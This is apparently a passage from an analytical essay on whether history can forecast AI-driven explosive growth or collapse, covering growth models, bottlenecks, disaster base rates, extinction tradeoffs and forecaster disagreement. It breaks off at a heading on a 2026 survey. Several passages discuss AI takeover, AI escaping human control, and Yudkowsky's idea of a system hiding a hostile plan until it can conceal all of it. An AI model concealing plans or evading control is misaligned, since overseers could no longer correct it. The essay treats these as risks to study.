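The fat tail of national disasters is a fact about the world, so more data would let us estimate it better but would not remove it. In the example with 16 observations, the tail is fat because the forecaster doesn't know the width of the curve. With 1,000 observations, the forecaster would know the width, and the forecast would be almost normal.

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth from AI could describe two kinds of uncertainty. If the outcome depends on luck, then among a hundred planets like this one, all about to develop the same AI, about ten would see explosive growth. If it depends on facts about AI and economies that nobody has yet worked out, nearly all of them would, or nearly none. A gambler would accept the same odds in both cases, but past frequencies are a good guide only in the first.

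The uncertainty in forecasts of 30 percent world growth comes mostly from ignorance about AI's effects rather than from chance. No large frontier economy has ever grown that fast, so past growth rates give no frequency for it. The absence of past booms is weaker evidence against these forecasts than it would be if booms were a matter of luck. Someone who gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance out of ignorance should also expect to revise that estimate substantially, up or down, as evidence about AI comes in, whereas an insurer who knows the rate of earthquakes learns little from one more quiet year.

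### Collapses that leave no record

The absence of any past collapse that killed everyone can mislead people about the risk of one, and no choice of prior fixes this. If such a collapse had happened, nobody would be here to count it. Suppose the chance of one had been 1 percent a year since 1870. Humanity would have had about a 21 percent chance of surviving the 155 years since then, and the survivors would see the same clean record that people see today. On this view, any historian would count zero such collapses whatever the risk was, so the count can't show that the risk was low.

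Disasters that only sometimes kill everyone are undercounted too. If a type of catastrophe strikes in 10 percent of centuries and ends civilisation half the time, only about 5 percent of the worlds that survive a given century will have had one. Survivors who trust their records will therefore underestimate its frequency by about half.

Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed the other outcome, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, humanity was more likely to survive if the risk was low, so its survival seems to be some evidence that the risk was low. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues along these lines that the supposed bias is not real. Even if he is right, survival since 1870 is weak evidence about small risks, for the same reason that 155 years without a boom are weak evidence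 about small chances of one.

The problem affects only collapses that leave no witnesses. A boom would leave witnesses, and so would the ruin of a single country, since its neighbours would still keep economic records. Forecasters have to rely on judgement for collapses without witnesses, and the formal distributions mostly exclude them. One of the ten economists whom Rennert and colleagues interviewed allowed for events that would end global civilisation. They dropped that expert's answers because such events were outside the survey's scope and incompatible with the assumptions of US federal policy analysis, and because the answers distorted the combined result. The lower end of their range, a decline of 0.6 percent a year, therefore assumes that civilisation survives.

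## Is AI too different from past technologies for their record to apply?

The historical record contains no explosive growth, so estimating its odds requires a view about AI itself. The estimate depends heavily on whether AI belongs in the same class as steam, electricity and computers. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest treating AI as the next phase of the automation that began with the industrial revolution, which lets economists use past experience to estimate its effects.

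People who expect explosive growth mostly reject the comparison with past technologies. Every earlier machine did only part of the work and people did the rest, so the supply of workers still limited output. AI might eventually do nearly all human work, including the research that produces new technology. Companies can build computers much faster than a population can grow, so labour would no longer be scarce.

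### Growth when machines can do every job

Suppose a country invests a fixed share of its output in capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. If output rises in proportion to capital, then

growth rate = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation

where depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. With saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year if annual output is a third of the capital stock. If annual output equals the capital stock, it grows by 20 percent.

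In today's economy, if capital earns a third of all income, doubling it without adding workers raises output by only about 26 percent. Each further round of investment adds less, so growth eventually depends on new technology and the number of workers. If machines could do every job, investment could expand the workforce as well as its tools, and its returns would stop falling.

Replacing workers isn't enough by itself to bring growth of 20 percent, though. Output is now roughly a third of the capital stock, and if that ratio stayed the same, full automation would bring growth of only 3.3 percent. Reaching 20 percent would require capital to be three times as productive, so growth depends heavily on what an AI worker costs.

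Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. This figure is based on one estimate of the human brain's computing speed and the price of computer hardware in 2023, and it assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain. At that cost, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output would grow by 30 percent a year, even without new technology. But the estimate of the brain's speed is very uncertain. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the paper's formula would give growth of about 6 percent, and depreciation would cancel most of that.

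Automated research would add a second effect. In their model, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^β, and a lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. Growth keeps accelerating if β + 0.32 is more than 1. While people do most of the work, β is close to capital's share of income, about 0.4, so the sum is well below 1. If AI can do all the work, β is close to 1 and growth accelerates, even though new ideas become harder to find.

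This would restore the link Davidson describes between output and the number of inventors, and it is the strongest reason to think the record since 1870 might not apply. But the theory describes an economy in which AI can replace people almost everywhere, and it doesn't show how an economy would reach that point.

### Why the last human tasks matter so much

The main counterargument is that the work AI can't do will hold back everything else. Suppose an economy uses two equally important kinds of task that are hard to substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when extra output of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of 0.5,

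output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

where a and b are the amounts of each kind of task. If both start at 1, output is 1. If AI raises a to 10, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes the first kind of task free and unlimited, output only doubles.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the general rule in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free, output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. The table applies this rule at three elasticities that economists have used in models of AI.

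| Share of costs that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly, all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| 33% (roughly, all office and professional work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. They cite the history of computers and studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour, most of which find elasticities below 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but as computing became cheap and abundant, the share of US business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Benjamin Jones made the same point in his review of Davidson's work, writing that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling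 with what those technologies don't do" (quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*).

The bottleneck argument is correct, but the table exaggerates the effect by holding the amount of remaining work fixed, as if everyone whose tasks became free stopped working. In the example with two kinds of task, if all of those people moved to the second kind and did it equally well, b would double and output would quadruple.

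A bottleneck that limits how large the economy can get also need not limit how fast it gets there. Even if output can only double, doubling within five years means growth of about 15 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a burst of automation could therefore bring very fast growth for a while, even if people remain essential for some work.

In their own simulations, Jones and Tonetti allow workers to move between tasks and the pace of automation to change. They first reconstruct the past by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each industry and period, a step they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then project two futures.

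- If automation continues as it has across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The second scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend. Still, the best-known model of bottlenecks also produces explosive growth once machines can do the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti disagree with the technologists mainly about when that will happen.

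Several people think these dates are too late. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding back production. It also suggests treating AI systems as a new kind of worker whose number grows with investment, and doubts that rates of progress measured over the past 40 years still hold. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. These criticisms are reasonable, but neither critic has modeled how much difference they make.

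### Models of growth under AI

The growth rates these models produce depend mostly on how much work their builders assume AI will do, and when. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate growth for a world in which AI can already do nearly everything. They wrote their review at the research group Epoch AI and later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, partly because governments might restrict AI.

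*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, models the transition. More computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI takes over more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Growth can be this fast under partial automation partly because GATE's default elasticity is about 0.61, the highest in the table above.

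With its default settings, GATE projects world growth of 23 percent in 2027, a figure met with disbelief on the economics podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. World growth in 2026 is about 3 percent, so the projection will almost certainly be wrong. Epoch AI offers the model as a tool for exploring scenarios, and users can change the settings. But a default projection that fails within two years suggests that the model overestimates how quickly businesses will make use of what AI can do.

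*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives the most detailed recent scenarios. Anthropic sells AI systems, and Anton Korinek is its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Charles Jones, the second author, also wrote the bottleneck paper with Tonetti. The table gives the assumptions and results of the 2026 scenarios for the United States at the start of 2030.

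| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

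Without AI, the economy in the model grows by 2 percent a year and labour receives 60 percent of income. AI handles 4, 12 or 30 percent of all work, found by multiplying the first two rows. In the substantial scenario, AI raises total factor productivity by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent, where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, representing the 57 percent gain. The rest of the 8.3 percent increase in GDP comes mainly from the extra capital that automation attracts.

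Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios and don't call them forecasts. The scenarios also leave out robots, financial crises and catastrophes. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, or 21 percent higher if investors supply capital less readily than assumed.

Automated research adds very little by 2030, making the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Growth reaches 15 percent because AI spreads, improves and takes over new tasks all at once. Output moves rapidly to a higher level, but growth that fast couldn't last long unless AI kept improving quickly or moved into physical work.

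Other models fall between the extremes. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that annual growth would average 3.8 percentage points higher with AI agents that act by themselves than with AI used only as a tool. That result assumes that developers manage to make such agents safe.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are improving extremely fast but think growth above 10 percent in rich countries is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold.

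**Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.** The slow electrification of American factories suggests that it won't. But AI might require less rebuilding than electricity did, because a company can give an AI system access to its software within a day, and new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. This argument is strongest for jobs done at a computer. Korinek and colleagues class 62 percent of American workers as cognitive workers, and the rest include builders, cleaners and drivers, whose work AI would need robots to do. Governments could also slow adoption, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they could do so for long, because countries would have to keep to an agreement that each had strong reasons to break.

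**For AI to drive rapid growth, people have to keep spending on the things it makes.** A product's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI-made goods are 20 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, they add 6 points to GDP growth. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 5 percent, the same output growth adds only 1.5 points. Moll and Imas think spending would shift to messy jobs that are hard to automate, services that customers want from a person, and goods that need scarce physical inputs such as land.

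One answer is that the more people spend on such things, the more a company can earn by automating them. But health care and education have taken a growing share of American spending for decades, and companies haven't yet automated much of either despite that incentive. Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. That is fair, since a shortage of land or energy might prevent 30 percent growth but still allow 10 percent.

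**Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest.** *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that a mass-market economy must decline under full automation because workers are also the customers. But if wages fall while output rises, the owners of capital receive the difference, and they can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as without AI, and income from capital is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate cognitive workers as a group. But their model leaves out falls in demand, so it can't rule out a fall in spending during the change.

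Investment is a more serious difficulty. Under the growth formula above, 20 percent growth requires people to save a quarter of their income. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so interest rates might have to rise a lot before they would save that much.

**AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy much economic value.** Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker who breaks one essential link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. But defenders will have AI too, and only very large losses would lower growth from 15 to 10 percent. Cyber incidents would have to cost more than 4 percent of GDP to do that in one year, and they would have to do additional damage on that scale every year to keep growth at 10 percent.

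**AI has to automate research and so cause explosive technological progress.** Anthropic's extreme scenario is a counterexample, at least for a short boom, because growth reaches 15 percent in its model even though automated research adds almost nothing. But the scenario assumes that AI will improve very quickly, which might not happen unless AI does much of the work of developing better AI. Without faster research, growth would also slow again once AI had spread through the economy. Automating research therefore matters less for a single year of 15 percent growth than for a decade of it.

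Moll and Imas are probably right about the next few years, mainly because of the first two conditions. Their list is weaker as a general argument, because some of the conditions only need to hold partly, and growth could reach 10 percent even if people still spent a good deal on human work. They also limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and say they aren't arguing about the economy in 2080 or 2100.

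Measured GDP could also leave out much of what AI does. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can infer little from economic theory alone about how fast GDP would grow under full automation, once people can buy new kinds of goods. Statisticians weight each product by its current share of spending. If people spend most of their money on the newest and scarcest products, GDP can grow slowly while older products become almost free.

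### What has happened by late 2026

AI is already doing a large part of the work at the companies that develop it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. But even inside an AI laboratory, automation is uneven enough to leave bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to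 serve models to users.

Investment has also risen quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), they plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, equivalent to more than 2 percent of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment data and share prices to calibrate a model of what might follow. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. This range is so wide that even people who treat the spending as evidence of a coming boom can't conclude much about its size.

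The national statistics show much less. Stan (2026), in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*, reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, credits AI spending with supporting world growth, and that Asian hardware makers have gained most. This growth comes from building data centres and chips, and doesn't yet show that AI has made other businesses more productive. Laying track similarly added to British output before railways did much for productivity. US GDP is growing by roughly 2 percent a year, and productivity growth in rich countries has barely risen.

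Even if a boom is coming, we would expect AI's effect on productivity to be too small to see in the statistics at this stage. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of labour tasks and that people used it for about 10 percent of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. With a productivity gain of about 40 percent, their formula implies that AI had raised total factor productivity by only 0.3 percent in total.

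Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios are almost identical up to mid-2026, and nearly all the difference comes after 2027. Weak productivity growth in 2026 is therefore good evidence against forecasts of a boom by now, such as GATE's default path, but almost no evidence about 2030. Rapid change inside AI companies doesn't show that the rest of the economy will change as fast, because software companies are among the easiest places to use AI. Moll and Imas suspect that people who work at AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings in this way.

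### Which comparisons with the past are useful

A comparison with a past case is useful if the causes of that outcome are also at work now. AI and the internet are both software, but this superficial similarity helps little in predicting growth unless the same things limit how much each can add to output. Forecasters should also choose their cases before looking at the results, because otherwise they can easily find a past technology to support any forecast.

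In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu argues that acceleration is close to a historical norm and that many countries have already grown by 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Catch-up growth shows that people can build factories, move to cities and change jobs quickly enough to support that rate. But those countries were copying methods from elsewhere, so their record is a poor guide to how quickly an economy can develop and learn to use something new.

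AI has so far resembled steam, electricity and computers in several ways that matter for growth. It started as a tiny part of the economy, and investment has come before measurable gains in productivity. Adoption is also slower than the technology's abilities would allow. In late 2025, only 18 percent of American firms used AI, and most of those used it for just a few tasks. In these respects, past technologies are a good guide to the next few years.

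The comparison with past technologies fails if AI becomes a substitute for workers in general. No earlier technology could do the jobs that people moved into after machines replaced them. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could find work at a railway company, because railways needed people. If AI can also do the new jobs, the process that kept labour scarce for two centuries stops. Earlier technologies also could not take over much of the research needed to improve them, which AI has begun to do.

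Bottlenecks make it especially hard to learn about full automation from the past. On Jones and Tonetti's estimates, the share of tasks automated in American business rose from about one third to four fifths without any lasting rise in growth. This is strong evidence that an economy can automate much of its work and still grow by 2 percent a year. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making half of all work free only doubles output, while making 95 percent of it free multiplies output by 20. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, and no economy has reached that stage.

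Clancy warns that people should trust a model less the further they take it from the conditions it was built to explain. That applies to both sides of the debate. Economists who expect bottlenecks to keep limiting growth have measured them in an economy where machines did only some of the work. Those who expect explosive growth rely on models that nobody has tested in an economy where labour isn't scarce.

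Labour's share of income may show which side is right before GDP does. The share fell only from about 65 to 58 percent between 1950 and 2023, even though machines took over nearly half of all tasks in American business, because people kept finding other work that employers valued. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it falls from 60 to 45 percent in under four years. A fall that large, together with faster growth, would be a clear sign that AI differs from earlier technologies. If the share falls but growth stays near 2 percent, AI is probably replacing workers without making the economy much more productive.

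## Does history say anything about a collapse caused by AI?

If AI can replace workers in general, past technologies are a poor guide to both how much growth it could bring and how much harm it could do. But AI might reduce output in some familiar ways, such as through a financial crash or a war, and economists can use past cases to estimate that damage. They have no past cases of people losing control of AI.

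### Five routes to a collapse

| Route | Closest past cause | Size of the fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment goes bust | Stock-market crashes | Usually under 10%, but 25% or more after 3% of peacetime crashes |
| Workers lose their incomes and stop spending | The Great Depression, which technology didn't cause | About 25% in the United States |
| Cyberattacks cripple the economy | Banking panics | No cyberattack has caused a national disaster |
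| AI contributes to a major war | The world wars | 27% on average in slumps where the country was fighting, and 74% in Germany |
| People lose control of AI or die out | None | No figure |

The financial route is the easiest to compare with the past. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) scenario in which AI disappoints investors, share prices crash, and American investment and Asian exports fall. World growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF expects growth of 3.4 percent in 2027, so a drop of 1.3 points would probably leave growth at about 2 percent.

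The boom in AI investment is unusually large. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. If all that spending stopped, the direct loss would be well below 10 percent of GDP. A collapse would require the bust to spread to banks, households and other businesses.

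In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, Barro and Ursúa (2009) found 232 crashes in 30 countries, counting any in which shares lost at least 25 percent after inflation. In 31 percent of these cases the economy also shrank by at least 10 percent, and in 10 percent it shrank by at least 25 percent. Wars explain many of the worst cases. For peacetime crashes, the published version, Barro and Ursúa (2017), puts the chance of the economy shrinking by at least 10 percent at 22 percent, and by at least 25 percent at 3 percent. These chances rise to 46 and 8 percent when a currency or banking crisis occurs during global distress. A depression accompanied the 55 percent fall in American shares between 1929 and 1931, but not the 42 percent fall between 2000 and 2002.

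No past technology has clearly caused a national slump by destroying jobs. In Axios' *Why AI could boost the economy faster than past technologies* (2024), Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, says she knows of no technology that has reduced employment on net. The Great Depression shows only how far output can fall when spending collapses. If machines do the work, output need not fall when employment does. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and they attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. They still expect the economy to grow 3.5 percent a year in that scenario.

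The damage from past cyberattacks has been tiny compared with the world economy. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the costliest so far, did about $10 billion of damage, or around 0.01 percent of world output. A future attack could do far more harm by stopping payments. Kurtenbach reports that an IMF official listed cyberthreats to the financial system among current risks. The odds of a banking crisis are probably a better guide to such an attack than the damage from past attacks, though they don't cover an attack that destroys banks' records.

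War has caused the largest national collapses since 1870. The historical record is a reasonable guide to how much damage another conventional war would do, but not to whether AI would make war more likely.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find no historical precedent, or even a close analogy, for the last route. The conquest of the Americas shows how badly people can fare against a rival with better technology. But the conquerors were human, and the diseases they carried caused a large share of the deaths.

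### What the disaster rate leaves out

Barro and Ursúa's disaster rate covers wars, financial crises, epidemics and political breakdowns. AI doesn't remove these causes, so a forecast of collapse should start with the risk that exists without it. OECD countries have had a disaster rate of about 0.5 percent a year since the Second World War. At that rate, a rich country has a 5 percent chance of a disaster in the next ten years even if AI does no harm. At the full historical rate of 3.6 percent a year, the chance is 31 percent.

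These figures are a lower bound only if AI leaves the older risks unchanged. AI could help develop vaccines that make epidemics less damaging, or weapons that make wars worse.

The same record can't be used to estimate the rate of AI-caused collapses. No AI capable of causing a collapse existed between 1870 and 2020, so the absence of AI-caused collapses in those years is not evidence of safety. With no relevant years to count, Laplace's rule gives the chance of at least one such collapse in the next m years as m / (m + 1), which is 50 percent for one year and 91 percent for ten. Those numbers come entirely from the rule's uniform prior and are useless as forecasts.

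### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology whose worst outcome has no base rate. Before the first test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier nuclear explosions to count, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and concluded that it could not.

The risk of nuclear war is harder to calculate because it depends on people. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years are good evidence against a yearly chance above about 3.6 percent, but they don't help us distinguish between much smaller risks. At 1 percent a year, there would still be a 44 percent chance of going 81 years without nuclear war. Survival bias may make the record even less informative.

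Forecasters can break the risk of nuclear war into steps, such as how often nuclear powers get into a crisis and how often a crisis escalates. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 provides some evidence about the first step and a little about the second. Forecasters can do the same for AI by counting cases in which systems evade their developers' controls, but they would still have to guess how often such failures lead to a catastrophe.

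The nuclear comparison is also limited because nobody can safely test how much damage an AI system would do if it escaped human control. Physicists could test bombs and measure the blast, so they knew roughly what one weapon would do to a city.

### Weighing growth against extinction

A 2025 chart by Wynne and Derr shows US GDP per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. In what they consider a more reasonable scenario, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which makes people a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. In another, GDP per person soars as machines end scarcity, and a third represents human extinction. Thornhill notes in *Who's right about AI* that central banks rarely model extinction, in which "GDP goes to zero".

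The two extreme lines are hypothetical, and Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either. GDP is also a strange measure of extinction. If no people were left, GDP per person would be undefined, and machines might keep producing things that nobody wants.

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

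extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ extra growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's annual consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. With these numbers, society should stop when the multiple reaches 10, because 1 percent × 10 = 10 percent.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1,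 society should not use AI at all in either case.

In a second model, extinction is a one-time risk when society adopts AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones describes the extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent a year in his models as "completely made up", so the models can show which risks would be worth taking but not how large the actual risk is.

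The same is true of his later work on spending to prevent a catastrophe. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The main calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. It assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which spending could eliminate. The figure falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and can fall to zero if spending does little to reduce the risk.

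### Are a boom and a collapse linked?

Jones argues that the two extremes are correlated, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Growiec and Prettner make the link explicit by dividing the future into four questions:

1. Does AI that can do every job better than people arrive?
2. If so, does it take over the most important decisions?
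3. If it takes over, do its goals conflict with human wellbeing?
4. If they don't at first, does it later go wrong in a way it can't correct?

In their view, growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow everything down. If the answer to each question is equally likely to be yes or no, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent and the chance of safe, explosive growth is 6 percent. If such AI is certain to arrive, both chances double. If instead the chance of conflicting goals falls from 50 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe drops to 16 percent and the chance of a safe boom rises to 9 percent. So evidence that AI is becoming more powerful should raise the chances of both outcomes, while evidence that people can make it safe should make a safe boom more likely and catastrophe less likely.

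The claim that explosive growth requires a takeover is doubtful. People could let AI do most of the work and keep the biggest decisions for themselves. This might limit the economy's eventual size but still allow several years of very fast growth.

Growth could also cause the danger directly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that competition for profit and speed makes companies neglect safety. That is plausible, but a richer society can spend more on safety. In Roodman's simulation, a boom leads to a collapse by exhausting natural resources, but only because he assumed that link.

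The case for treating the boom and collapse tails separately is strongest for a financial bust, which becomes more likely if AI falls short of expectations, so evidence for a productivity boom should reduce the odds of one. A technology can also threaten catastrophe without any prospect of explosive growth, as nuclear weapons do. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up the world economy. Replacing millions of workers requires AI that is cheaper than they are, while a single system costing $1 million a day might be enough to gain political power.

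### Catastrophe without a boom

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published debate, Yudkowsky expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He thinks that regulation and slow adoption will keep AI from transforming the economy, and that the most advanced systems will be research prototypes that few businesses use. A system that could hide most of a hostile plan, but not all of it, would also have a reason to wait until it could hide the whole plan.

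He compares the danger to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction is about 22,000 times smaller after 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 times it is about 22,000 times larger. Similarly, a small improvement in AI's ability to improve itself could have an enormous effect. But the analogy doesn't show that AI has such a threshold, or that AI would cross it before weaker systems had changed the economy.

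The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects weaker AI systems to be very profitable before more powerful ones arrive. He predicts that world output will double within four years, or grow about 19 percent a year, before it ever doubles within a single year. But Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

European expansion is one loose precedent for the view that power can shift before economic growth accelerates. Kokotajlo points out that European empires controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world growth accelerated sharply. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and the conquests took two centuries.

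Growth figures so far don't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The IMF expects world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, with expensive oil offsetting some of the boost from AI investment. Yudkowsky expected no boom at this stage, but the boom Christiano expects could still come.

Growth is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an AI catastrophe, especially when it stays normal. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, expects half of such catastrophes to follow a boom, and thinks a boom has a 20 percent chance if there is no catastrophe. Seeing a boom should raise the forecaster's estimate of the risk to about 22 percent, but seeing none should lower it only to about 6.5 percent. If Yudkowsky is right and no boom comes first, normal growth gives no reassurance. Any warning would have to come from tests of what AI systems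 can do and whether people can control them.

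## What odds do forecasters give, and why do they disagree?

Forecasters disagree widely about the odds of a boom. In one tournament, AI experts gave ten times the probability that skilled generalist forecasters did to a year of 15 percent world growth. Most economists expect growth to stay near its historical trend, while some leaders of AI companies expect 10 percent a year or more.

### The 2022 tournament

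From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. The participants were 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams.

Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. After the debate, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25 percent. Spread evenly over 78 years, the final estimates imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,100 for the superforecasters and 1 in 270 for the experts. We can't tell from history which estimate is better, because Laplace's rule gives anything from 0.4 to 32 percent over a similar period, depending on the prior.

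The participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. Many of the specialists also had ties to the effective altruism movement, whose members worry more than most people about AI, so the 25 percent may not represent the views of AI researchers in general.

In a 2023 follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to argue for two months. They discussed the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, not growth. The worried group ended at about 20 percent and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent, almost as far apart as when they began. Most people on both sides expected powerful AI this century, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards.

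### The 2026 survey

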